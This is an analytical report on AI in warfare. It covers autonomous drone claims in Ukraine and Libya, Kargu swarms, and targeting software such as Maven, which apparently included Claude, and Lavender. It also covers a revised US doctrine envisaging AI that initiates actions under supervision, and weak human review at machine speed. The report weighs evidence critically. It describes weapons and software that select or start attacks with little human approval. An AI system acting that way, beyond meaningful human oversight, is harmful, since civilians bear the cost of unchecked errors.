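In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, or about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, which would have been about a million. Ukraine had published no such target, and the estimate doesn't show how many the military received. One Ukrainian maker, NORDA Dynamics, has reportedly delivered more than 50,000 lock-on modules to front-line units, so the technology has moved beyond trials.

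### Following a target or searching for one

A drone with terminal guidance may use the same camera and computer as one that searches for a class of target, but the searching drone, rather than a person, selects what to destroy.

Israel's Harpy drone searches for enemy radars, which suit autonomous targeting because their signals reveal their position and type. If a crew switches its radar off between threats, a distant human operator might also have too little time to respond. The Harpy's capabilities are largely undisputed, but its use in particular battles is harder to establish.

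Recognising a tank is harder because it doesn't send out a signal that identifies it. The software has to pick it out of an image that may also contain trees, wrecks, decoys and tractors. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, sells a module, about the size of a bar of soap, that runs a model for classifying objects, including tanks, artillery, infantry, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. The company told CSIS that the module detects targets and locks on from 1 kilometre away, and that users can upload missions to find and destroy targets within a set zone without any communication.

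This last claim comes from the seller. CSIS describes independent detection and attack as the company's goal, and the three-mile flight without GPS that it mentions was a test of navigation. The list of object types also does not establish how the drone would treat civilian cars, since a model that recognises them could be set up to help it avoid or attack them. In Ukraine, soldiers on both sides drive civilian vehicles, so even a correct label may not identify who is inside.

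The most serious recent claim that a fielded weapon searches for its own targets is about Russia's V2U. According to Just Security, Russia deployed it in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition. It reportedly uses AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator at any stage.

Ukrainian intelligence is well placed to examine drones that crash on its territory, but it is one side in the war and has a reason to stress the danger of Russian weapons. The evidence that the V2U can select targets is stronger than the evidence that it has done so in an attack. Investigators could find a computer and recognition software in a recovered drone, but it would be harder to prove from the remains that the software chose the target in a particular attack, because a crew could have given the drone coordinates beforehand.

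The claim may be consistent with CSIS's finding that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine. Most of the CSIS study concerns Ukrainian systems, and many of its examples date from 2024, before the reported deployment of the V2U. The study also defines autonomy strictly, as achieving goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings, so a drone could select and engage a vehicle without meeting that definition.

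Operation Spiderweb falls between following and searching. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters. According to Just Security, operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could identify and rank targets by camera and keep flying after losing the signal. If an operator chose a row of bombers and the software chose one bomber from it, a person had still selected the target group under the American definition.

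Satellite images confirmed that the attack destroyed aircraft, but they cannot show how much of the aiming the software did. The parked bombers were unusually easy targets for a vision system because they were large, had distinctive shapes and didn't move. The attack's success is therefore weak evidence of how the same software would perform on a road full of trucks.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. It became the best-known example of an autonomous weapon because of two sentences in a report to the Security Council by the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). The report is more than 500 pages long and covers breaches of the arms embargo.

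In March 2020 Libya's internationally recognised government began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then hunted down and "remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to their operators, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

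News reports around the world took this to mean that a drone had attacked people without human control, but the wording supports a weaker claim. The word "or" leaves open whether the Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted aircraft carried out any particular attack, and "remotely engaged" normally suggests a person at the controls. The second sentence is more direct, but an operator could still use a link to fly a drone programmed to work without one.

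The UN report describes no Kargu-2 attack with a date, place and victim. Commentary in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the panel did not explicitly say that autonomous weapons had killed anyone without supervision. It also says that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties", but in the UN report that phrase refers to Pantsir air-defence systems, so it is not evidence of how many people the drones killed.

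The panel gave no separate source for its sentences on the Kargu-2. A general note a few paragraphs earlier lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, research papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The panel's table of embargo violations includes the transfer of the Kargu-2 from Turkey, identified on 27 May 2020, and refers to a one-page infographic. This is much stronger evidence that the drone was in Libya than of how it chose its targets.

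The same table lists a Harpy, identified that April. The Harpy's ability to find and attack targets on its own is much less disputed than the Kargu-2's, but the Harpy received little of the attention. The entry shows only that the weapon reached Libya, not that anyone fired it.

Turkey and the state-owned manufacturer, STM, rejected the claim about the Kargu-2. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator has to press a button to attack, according to the EurAsian Times. Ismail Demir, then Turkey's head of defence procurement, said that a person controls navigation to the target and gives the final order. But he conceded that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field", according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*.

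Both men had reasons to deny it. The UN panel had accused Turkey of breaking an arms embargo, and a reputation for uncontrolled attacks could put off some buyers. Their denials also describe how the Turkish armed forces use the drone, not how Libyan operators used it. On this evidence, the Kargu-2 was probably in Libya and could probably attack without a link to an operator, but it is unknown whether it ever did so there.

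### When there are more drones than pilots

An FPV drone normally needs a pilot's full attention, so an army that doubles its drones has to find more pilots or give each pilot more drones. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and its officials told CSIS that their central aim is to take people out of direct combat.

Machines that replace soldiers at the front can still depend on human operators. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and the surviving machines withdrew afterwards. People operated all of them remotely. An attack like this protects soldiers but may need as many operators as an ordinary one.

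The Fourth Law plans to save labour by adding functions to its terminal guidance in stages. The company wants its drones to drop bombs and return, recognise targets, navigate without GPS, and take off and land by themselves. A pilot would then only have to launch a drone and mark a point on a map. The company was still testing the bombing and target recognition functions when it spoke to CSIS. A bombing module has since gone on sale. An operator still designates the target, and the software calculates when to release the bomb.

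Swarms would save more labour because the drones exchange information and divide up the work themselves, so one person can direct many of them. CSIS found only small experiments with such swarms in Ukraine. In news reports, "swarm" may also mean a large number of separately piloted drones that arrive together.

STM has made stronger public claims than the Ukrainian companies. It says its drones detect targets, share the information, distribute tasks and adjust their routes in flight. No central computer runs the group, so the others can carry on if the enemy shoots one down. The aim is to attack from many directions at once and overwhelm the defences.

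STM has tested a group of Kargu drones with live anti-personnel warheads in front of senior Turkish commanders, and reported precise, synchronised hits and "full marks" from the officers. TurDef's *Single-drone era ends as STM tests live swarm strike* explains that the operator sets and supervises the mission but does not have to approve each attack. The operator is therefore on the loop, and the swarm is an acting system. The article also cautions that how far such drones' decisions will extend is still an open question.

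This is a change from 2021, when STM's chief executive defended the Kargu-2 by saying that a person must press a button. The new design shows that STM now treats attacks without individual approval as a selling point. It doesn't prove that the 2021 statement was false, since the company may have developed the swarm later. The evidence is still a test that the seller staged and described, and test ranges rarely combine jamming, civilians and friendly troops as a battlefield does.

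### Evidence of use and evidence of choice

For most of these weapons, the evidence that armed forces have used them is better than the evidence that the weapons chose their own targets:

| Weapon | Evidence of use in combat | Evidence on who chose the target |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Official accounts over many years | The gun, in automatic mode: official descriptions and a known accident |
| Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance | Interviews with operators and makers | The pilot: consistent accounts and demonstrations |
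| Harpy | For Libya, an official report of a transfer, not an attack | The drone: long-established design |
| V2U | Ukrainian intelligence | The drone: Ukrainian intelligence only |
| Spiderweb quadcopters | Independent satellite images of the damage | Operators chose groups of aircraft: published accounts |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Official report with few stated sources | Disputed: the UN panel suggests the drone, Turkey and STM name a person |
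| Kargu swarm | None, only a live test | The drones, within a mission an operator sets: seller and trade press |

*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains why this gap is hard to close. A drone that attacks by itself looks the same from the ground as one with a remote pilot. Survivors of the attacks in Libya could have described the drones' shape and the damage, but they could not tell whether a radio link was active, and a video of a strike would not show this either. The best proof would be the weapon's records together with the orders its crew received, but an army at war has little reason to release either.

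### Reports from 2026

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones accounted for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). He also called for an "Army of Robots". The 95% includes strikes in which a pilot controlled the drone until impact, so it doesn't measure how autonomous the drones are.

Other reports from Ukraine describe only partial autonomy. The Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), an article on flying without GPS or constant communication, that AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and change course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, "Jack", an AI drone programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, described existing systems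 as having "task-level autonomy", such as tracking a target or steering the last stretch towards it. He said fully independent killer robots did not yet exist. He works on these systems and may know them better than any outside observer, but he speaks only for the Ukrainian side.

There is less evidence from the Middle East. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) mentions drone swarms and other robotic tactics in conflicts around the region, but not who or what selected the targets. Just Security finds that AI automated or advised on steps before and after weapons were fired in the war in Iran. Those steps concern planning and assessment, so they do not show that the weapons themselves searched for targets.

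### A command for autonomous warfare

The US has started to reorganise its forces around drones. When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, he argued that the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt, not the superiority of one type of drone. The command is to bring buying and operations closer together so that soldiers can tell engineers what failed and quickly get an improved version. It would also have some of the powers of an armed service.

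A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command for its start in October 2027. The November memo that Vincent obtained requires the team to confer with Congress about those powers by the end of December and to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. Hegseth is also creating career paths for robotics specialists, and those paths will probably outlast any particular model of drone.

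The individual services are making changes too. A 1 October memo directs the Army to set up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). Each service will have its own component of the new joint command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth had already ordered that a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems be created by early July (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

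Despite the command's name, its approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", meaning the enemy should have to spend more than the US. As Vincent quotes it, the mission does not call for weapons that select their own targets, so a fleet of remotely piloted drones could satisfy it. CSIS found that Ukrainian sources also use "autonomous" loosely, often for anything unmanned.

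The name is therefore weak evidence that American weapons are acting more independently. The command could still make them more independent over time. If it buys very large numbers of cheap drones, it will face the same shortage of pilots as Ukraine, and software that lets one person run many drones will become more attractive.

### Why commanders hold back

Ukraine has about as strong a reason to automate as any country could have, yet its forces still insist that people decide whether to attack. Its officials want autonomy in nearly every other function, from gathering intelligence to tracking targets. CSIS reports several reasons for leaving the decision to attack with people, and better technology could remove some of them.

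Sensors fail in bad weather, and software loses fast or camouflaged targets. Russian troops keep changing their decoys and disguises, so a model that worked last month may need new training data. Commanders also find it hard to predict what an AI model will do in a situation unlike its training, or to understand its mistakes afterwards. Just Security also warns that an enemy could hack the weapon.

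The risk to a commander's own troops is especially hard to manage in this war because Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so software cannot determine which side a tank belongs to just by recognising it as a T-72. A pilot may know from the radio or the map that a friendly unit has just moved forward, but a drone searching under jamming would not receive that information unless someone had loaded it before launch.

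Even with better software, the Ukrainian officials and companies expect people to keep making the most important ethical and strategic judgments. For example, a commander may decline to attack a legitimate target because the strike would reveal a secret position, interrupt a surrender or use up a drone needed an hour later.

These reasons matter less when the target is another drone. The Fourth Law has proposed placing sentry drones in front of a trench, where they would watch the sky, launch by themselves when an enemy FPV drone approached, and ram it or explode beside it. A mistake would often destroy only a cheap aircraft, and the soldiers in the trench would have seconds to respond. The argument for letting such a drone act alone is much the same as the Navy's argument for the Phalanx's automatic mode.

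## How much of target selection and strike planning has passed to software?

Most attacks by aircraft and long-range missiles begin at a headquarters, where staff may choose the targets hours or days before anyone launches a weapon. Armed forces now do much of this work with decision-support systems, which are software that proposes targets, priorities or plans for people to act on. These systems are assistive because a person must approve their proposals before anything happens. But they can sort through far more targets than a human staff could, and the US relied on them heavily in its 2026 war with Iran. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the US carried out precision strikes in that war at a higher rate than ever before in its modern history.

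### Six stages of an attack

The US military divides the kill chain into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. If the target is a truck that carries a missile launcher, the work divides roughly like this:

| Stage | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Scans video, satellite images and reports, and marks possible launchers | Decide where to look, and check the marks |
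| Fix | Combines sources to work out the truck's position | Confirm what it is and where it is |
| Track | Updates the position as new data arrive | Watch for changes, such as civilians nearby |
| Target | Ranks the truck against other targets, and suggests a weapon and a unit | Verify the intelligence, review the law, and approve or refuse |
| Engage | Formats and sends the order, and may steer the weapon | Launch the weapon |
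| Assess | Helps compare images from before and after | Judge the damage and whether to attack again |

Software has taken over the most work in finding and fixing targets, the first two stages of targeting. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the Pentagon's main targeting programme, singles out both as steps that AI speeds up, according to GZERO Media (2026).

The last stage, checking the results of a strike, gets much less attention. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, says the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of an operation afterwards. He also says armed forces rarely ask for AI features that help prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. They ask for speed instead. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* calls time the most compelling measure of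 AI's effectiveness in targeting. However, a fast process can still select the wrong building.

### How a detection moves through Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to train software to recognise objects in drone video. Google was an early partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir took its place. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, that US forces were using Maven's algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia from December 2017.

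The Maven Smart System is Palantir's software for bringing the results together on a digital map. According to Manson, more than 179 data feeds now flow into it. Accounts by officials, researchers and an Army officer suggest that a target passes through it roughly as follows:

1. Software marks an object in an image, or connects several reports about the same place. This is a detection.
2. An operator moves the detection into a workflow, a queue of steps much like the one an office uses to process invoices.
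3. Staff add intelligence to the entry, while software sorts and correlates what is already there.
4. Software suggests which unit is best placed to attack.
5. Analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike, and a commander approves or refuses it.
6. After approval, software can write the order in the correct format and send it to the unit.

Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* describes a Palantir video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the second step. Stanley said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Some of the time Maven saves therefore comes from removing clerical work, and an officer who no longer has to copy coordinates between screens has not given up any judgment.

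Users of these systems can design workflows in which steps run one after another or in parallel, according to *Beyond Targeting*, a Georgetown University study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). A headquarters could have lawyers finish their review before anyone picks a weapon, or have both happen at once to save time. The Army's targeting manual gives commanders final approval, but each headquarters decides much of how thoroughly a target is checked before it reaches its commander.

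Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a 20-person team in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the best-known claim about Maven, but the comparison spans 19 years, so the difference probably also reflects better sensors and networks. The corps' first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well. Even if the real reduction in staff is much smaller, far fewer people now handle each target, which leaves fewer chances for someone to notice that a detail looks wrong, but also fewer chances for someone to mistype a coordinate.

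Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a "program of record", the Pentagon's term for a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that Feinberg promised stable funding in his memo and that every regional command was already using the software. The new status makes Maven harder to cancel but does not by itself change who approves a strike.

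### What a language model adds

Maven's first algorithms took a frame of video and returned labels such as "truck". A language model works mainly on text, so it can read intelligence reports and a commander's priorities, then write a summary, a ranked list or a draft plan.

During the Iran war, Maven included Anthropic's model Claude, whose military use was later the subject of a legal dispute between the company and the Pentagon. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, describes Claude as an extra "reasoning layer" within Maven. Lyngaas's sources said tools like Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. According to Manson, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day afterwards.

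A commander might ask a language model for the ten targets whose loss would do most to stop the enemy launching missiles. The model has to compare a radar with a fuel depot and judge how much weight to give an eight-month-old report. It then lists ten targets with a short reason for each. These reasons are useful because an officer can check them, but the model can write an equally fluent reason for a bad choice. To find out whether a target left off the list should have been on it, the officer would have to read the source reports, which is the work the model was meant to save.

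Software that can draft a whole air campaign is further off. The US military normally takes 72 hours to plan a day's flights, including matching weapons to targets and assigning aircraft. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that AI could greatly shorten this, but the system they propose does not exist yet. They think the main obstacle is data rather than software, because much of the necessary information is in slides and spreadsheets that units keep in their own formats.

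### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed allegations that officers accepted targets from software with little checking concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described the Gospel, a system that recommended buildings to attack, and Lavender, which scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants.

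The officers made these claims about Lavender:

- It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.
- The army approved wide use of its lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 10% were wrong.
- Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.
- The army allowed the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander.

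If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have approved all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour days.

The officers also said that the length of the list depended on the minimum score the army used to count someone as a militant. Lowering it could add thousands of people before any officer looked at a name. The army's choice of that minimum may have affected more lives than any single approval.

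The Israeli army denied that it used an AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It also rejected the claims about civilian deaths, saying it assessed each strike individually. It did not dispute that the Gospel existed, and in 2023 it had advertised the system as a way to produce targets quickly.

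All six officers were anonymous, and nobody has published the approval records that could confirm their figures. But the army's denial is not entirely convincing, because the Guardian later reported on a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find members of Hamas. The army's rules may well have required an independent examination that officers under pressure completed in 20 seconds, in which case both accounts would be partly true.

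The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, which commanders have to judge case by case. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, warns that decision-support systems may reduce this judgment to a calculation. The alleged limits on civilian deaths, with a fixed allowance for each rank of militant, would do that. According to the officers, though, the army set the allowance, so it cannot be blamed on the software.

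### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The published figures for American strikes are totals for different periods, so the pace has to be worked out from them:

| Period | Targets the US struck | Average pace |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | About 1,000 | One every 86 seconds |
| First 96 hours | About 2,000 | One every 3 minutes |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | One every 4 minutes |

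The first figure comes from Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The second comes from a sworn declaration in which Stanley stated that the military had used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* confirmed that the declaration was authentic. The third figure comes from the Washington Institute.

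Judging by the totals, the pace fell by two-thirds after the first day. The US struck about 330 targets a day over the next three days and about 320 a day for the rest of the 38 days. The later rate would be somewhat higher if, as O'Connor reports, the total reached 13,000 within a month. The first day's surge probably drew on targets that staff had prepared before the war. The surge is therefore better evidence that software helped organise a very large attack than that it found 1,000 new targets in a day.

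Software does not seem to have limited the pace of strikes later on. If Maven could process 5,000 targets a day, it could handle about 15 times as many as the US was striking. The limit may have been aircraft, munitions, approvals or a shortage of targets worth attacking. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

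Critics argue that people could not have reviewed strikes properly at this speed. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review each target. The published totals alone don't show that reviews were inadequate. If 20 people each spent 12 hours a day only reviewing targets, they would have 44 minutes of working time per target at 330 targets a day, 14 minutes at 1,000 and less than 3 minutes at 5,000. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets in Iran, but the calculation suggests that careful review was possible at the usual pace and would have become very difficult if staff had tried to keep up with everything the software could produce.

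Some of the most dramatic claims about speed concern other tasks. Cooper said that AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, but he was describing data handling, not a commander's approval. The Washington Institute reports that, according to the head of Air Force special operations, intelligence warning crews about threats to their aircraft now reached the cockpit in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

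It is also unclear how many strikes depended on Maven. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, an opinion article from July 2026, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" could mean that the software proposed the target, or only that the target appeared on its map.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that the attack killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported at least 168 children killed. The Pentagon investigated but had not released its findings by late November, so there was no public official finding on whether software contributed.

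Unofficial accounts differ on AI's role. According to O'Connor, news reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), by the Army officer Matthew Fecteau, argues that AI was probably not the source of the failure. In his account, the targeting system probably relied on old intelligence that did not show how close the school was to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and people then validated the strike using satellite images.

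Fecteau's explanation seems plausible, but on his account the software still passed on an error, even if it did not make it, by proposing a target based on information that was no longer true. A warning that the information was old might have prompted someone to check it again. An investigation would need to establish whether Maven gives such warnings and whether anyone saw one in this case.

People make the same kind of mistake without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. Lewis told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies current practice can speed up such errors. Software as accurate as the staff it replaced could still lead to more deaths if it were used to strike more targets. If one target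 in a thousand were wrong, a campaign against 1,000 targets would contain about one mistake, and a campaign against 13,000 would contain about 13.

### The case that people still decided

American officials have consistently said that humans make the final decision on lethal force. Cooper wrote in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Defense Secretary Hegseth told the Senate that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to Lyngaas. President Trump told Time magazine that he would not allow AI to make such decisions, Good Morning America (2026) reported.

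All three men have an obvious interest in giving this answer, so Fecteau's more detailed defence is more useful. He argues that critics wrongly imagine strikes going ahead in seconds without meaningful review. He says the software sorts and ranks information, but its recommendations must still meet strict criteria and pass through analysts, lawyers and a commander. Nothing published about the Iran war contradicts this.

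Software may also leave commanders better informed. Joseph Votel, who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. A commander with a summary of all the available reports is exercising judgment at least as good as that of one whose staff has read only half of them.

These assurances can be carelessly worded, though. *Targeting at Machine Speed* calls for commanders to remain "the final arbiters of lethal force" and describes this as keeping a human on the loop. A commander who makes the final decision on each attack is in the loop, which is a much stronger safeguard.

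Fecteau himself worries that operators will increasingly confirm a model's reasoning without challenging it, and experiments on over-trust in machines give some support to this concern. His defence therefore shows that people approved the strikes, but not how independent their judgement was.

### AI that starts actions

In June 2026 Manson reported for Bloomberg that the Pentagon had approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. This doctrine is the armed forces' official guidance on how to choose and attack targets. The Pentagon has not published the new text, and the last public edition dates from 2018.

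Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, recounts Bloomberg's report on the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine. Under existing procedures, a human operator starts each action, but the new doctrine foresees systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, quotes the doctrine's description of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

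Wondrasek, writing on a software company's website, concludes that this ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. That goes further than the quoted words, because an "action" in targeting need not be an attack. Software that detects a suspicious truck can start an action without firing a weapon, by sending a drone for a closer look or adding the truck to a list of targets. The quoted words could also cover a system that attacks unless someone objects, and the public cannot tell from these reports whether the full text excludes it.

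A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current tools, so the statement does not contradict a doctrine about future ones. According to Wondrasek, the doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and acknowledges that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas but offers no ethical guidelines for them.

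The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) reports that the service released new targeting doctrine on 1 May, incorporating updates from the joint version, including 50 revised definitions. The newsletter's summary mentions new requirements on civilian harm but not AI, although its summary of another publication, on weapons of mass destruction, does mention AI. This suggests that the Air Force did not regard AI as the main change in its targeting doctrine, but a one-paragraph summary could easily leave out something important.

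| | In use in 2026 | Envisaged |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Software flags possible targets for people to check | AI starts some steps itself, under supervision |
| Planning | Software ranks targets and suggests units | AI drafts and tests whole plans |
| Approving attacks | A commander approves, according to officials | Unclear from reports of the unpublished doctrine |

Scale AI, an American company that sells military AI, uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that go beyond collecting information and, in a passage quoted by Just Security, "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions". The agents would work alongside human staff and propose courses of action to commanders. Just Security notes that it is unclear where such systems would fall under the Pentagon's rules on autonomy, which are written for weapons.

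An agent of this kind might notice that a launcher has moved, request a new satellite image, rerun the ranking, compare three ways of attacking and present the best one to a commander. The commander would still approve the attack, but the agent would have chosen which image to request and which two options to drop. The term is mainly evidence of what companies hope to sell. The Pentagon is at least interested. In March 2025 it launched Thunderforge, a project to bring AI into military planning, with Scale AI as the lead contractor.

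According to SecurityWeek, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US special operations, said he could see a future in which AI determines what targets to hit, provided that people can be confident it will direct violence only where they intend.

### Can advice settle who gets attacked?

Commanders can choose only from the targets they are shown. If software sorts 5,000 candidates and a force has the means to attack 330, the ranking largely determines which ones anyone examines closely. An officer can remove a bad target from the list but is unlikely to notice that a better one was left out.

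A single detection can also lead to an attack that probably would not have happened otherwise. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi reports, drawing on Manson's book, that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that American staff had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. A passenger named Barakat lost his right arm, and his two friends died. He said they had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

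Maven's detection of the vehicle was a necessary part of the attack if the staff would not otherwise have seen it in time, although Maven gave no order and fired nothing.

Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that the software only advises and the commander still decides. If a soldier had spotted the vehicle instead, nobody would say that the soldier had decided to attack it. The commander could have waited, asked for a closer look or let it go. Commanders have always depended on staff to filter information, and the general who approved a target list in 1991 had not read every report behind it. The law supports this view, since it holds commanders responsible for their decisions whatever tools they use.

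This reply is right about responsibility but less convincing about how targets get chosen, because software works at a larger scale than a human adviser. An analyst's mistaken idea of what a militant's car looks like affects the targets on one desk, whereas a model with the same flaw repeats it across every feed it scans. Feldstein made a similar point to O'Connor, warning that design flaws can cause outsized problems when software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. An analyst is also easier to question than a model about what seemed suspicious.

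Maven's effect on civilians is hard to measure. Shabibi's investigation found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived and found no evidence that the software reduced it. But the number of strikes that involved Maven is still classified, and the US also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, which could explain much of the increase.

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Part of the difficulty is that people now make some of the choices long before a commander approves a strike. Somebody chose which vehicles Maven's algorithms would learn to recognise and, according to the Israeli officers, the score that made a person a target. An investigator who questioned only the commander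 would miss these earlier choices.

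## Does a person who only supervises still control the outcome?

To control the outcome, a supervisor needs enough time before the system acts, accurate information about what it is about to do, enough understanding to recognise a mistake, and a working way to stop it. If any one of these is missing, the system will probably do the same thing whether or not someone is watching.

The most detailed evidence comes from air defence, where crews have worked with highly automated weapons for decades and officials have investigated the worst accidents.

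### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, the most sophisticated air-defence system of its day, but the computers only assisted the captain, who decided to fire.

The crew were already in a gunfight with Iranian speedboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what happened next:

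1. An operator queried the aircraft's transponder, which replies with an identifying code, and saw a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The Airbus was not sending that code. The operator had to adjust the equipment's range by hand to follow the aircraft, so it may have picked up a fighter still on the ground at the airport.
2. The operator announced an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the label.
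3. The crew radioed repeated warnings and got no answer.
4. A petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, though the radar showed it climbing steadily. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the altitude on the screen in front of him.
5. The captain gave the order to fire. The airliner was about nine miles away, at more than 13,000 feet.

Just over seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain had known of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, but was mostly occupied with the boats. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, estimated that the captain actually had less than a minute to decide.

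The investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. Medical experts thought the petty officer might have experienced "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who already believes in a threat rejects information that doesn't fit. The adviser later said he "had no reason to doubt" the people reporting to him.

The senior reviewers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it settled the decision. The chairman still recommended that the large shared screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, because officers had to look back and forth between displays to find out.

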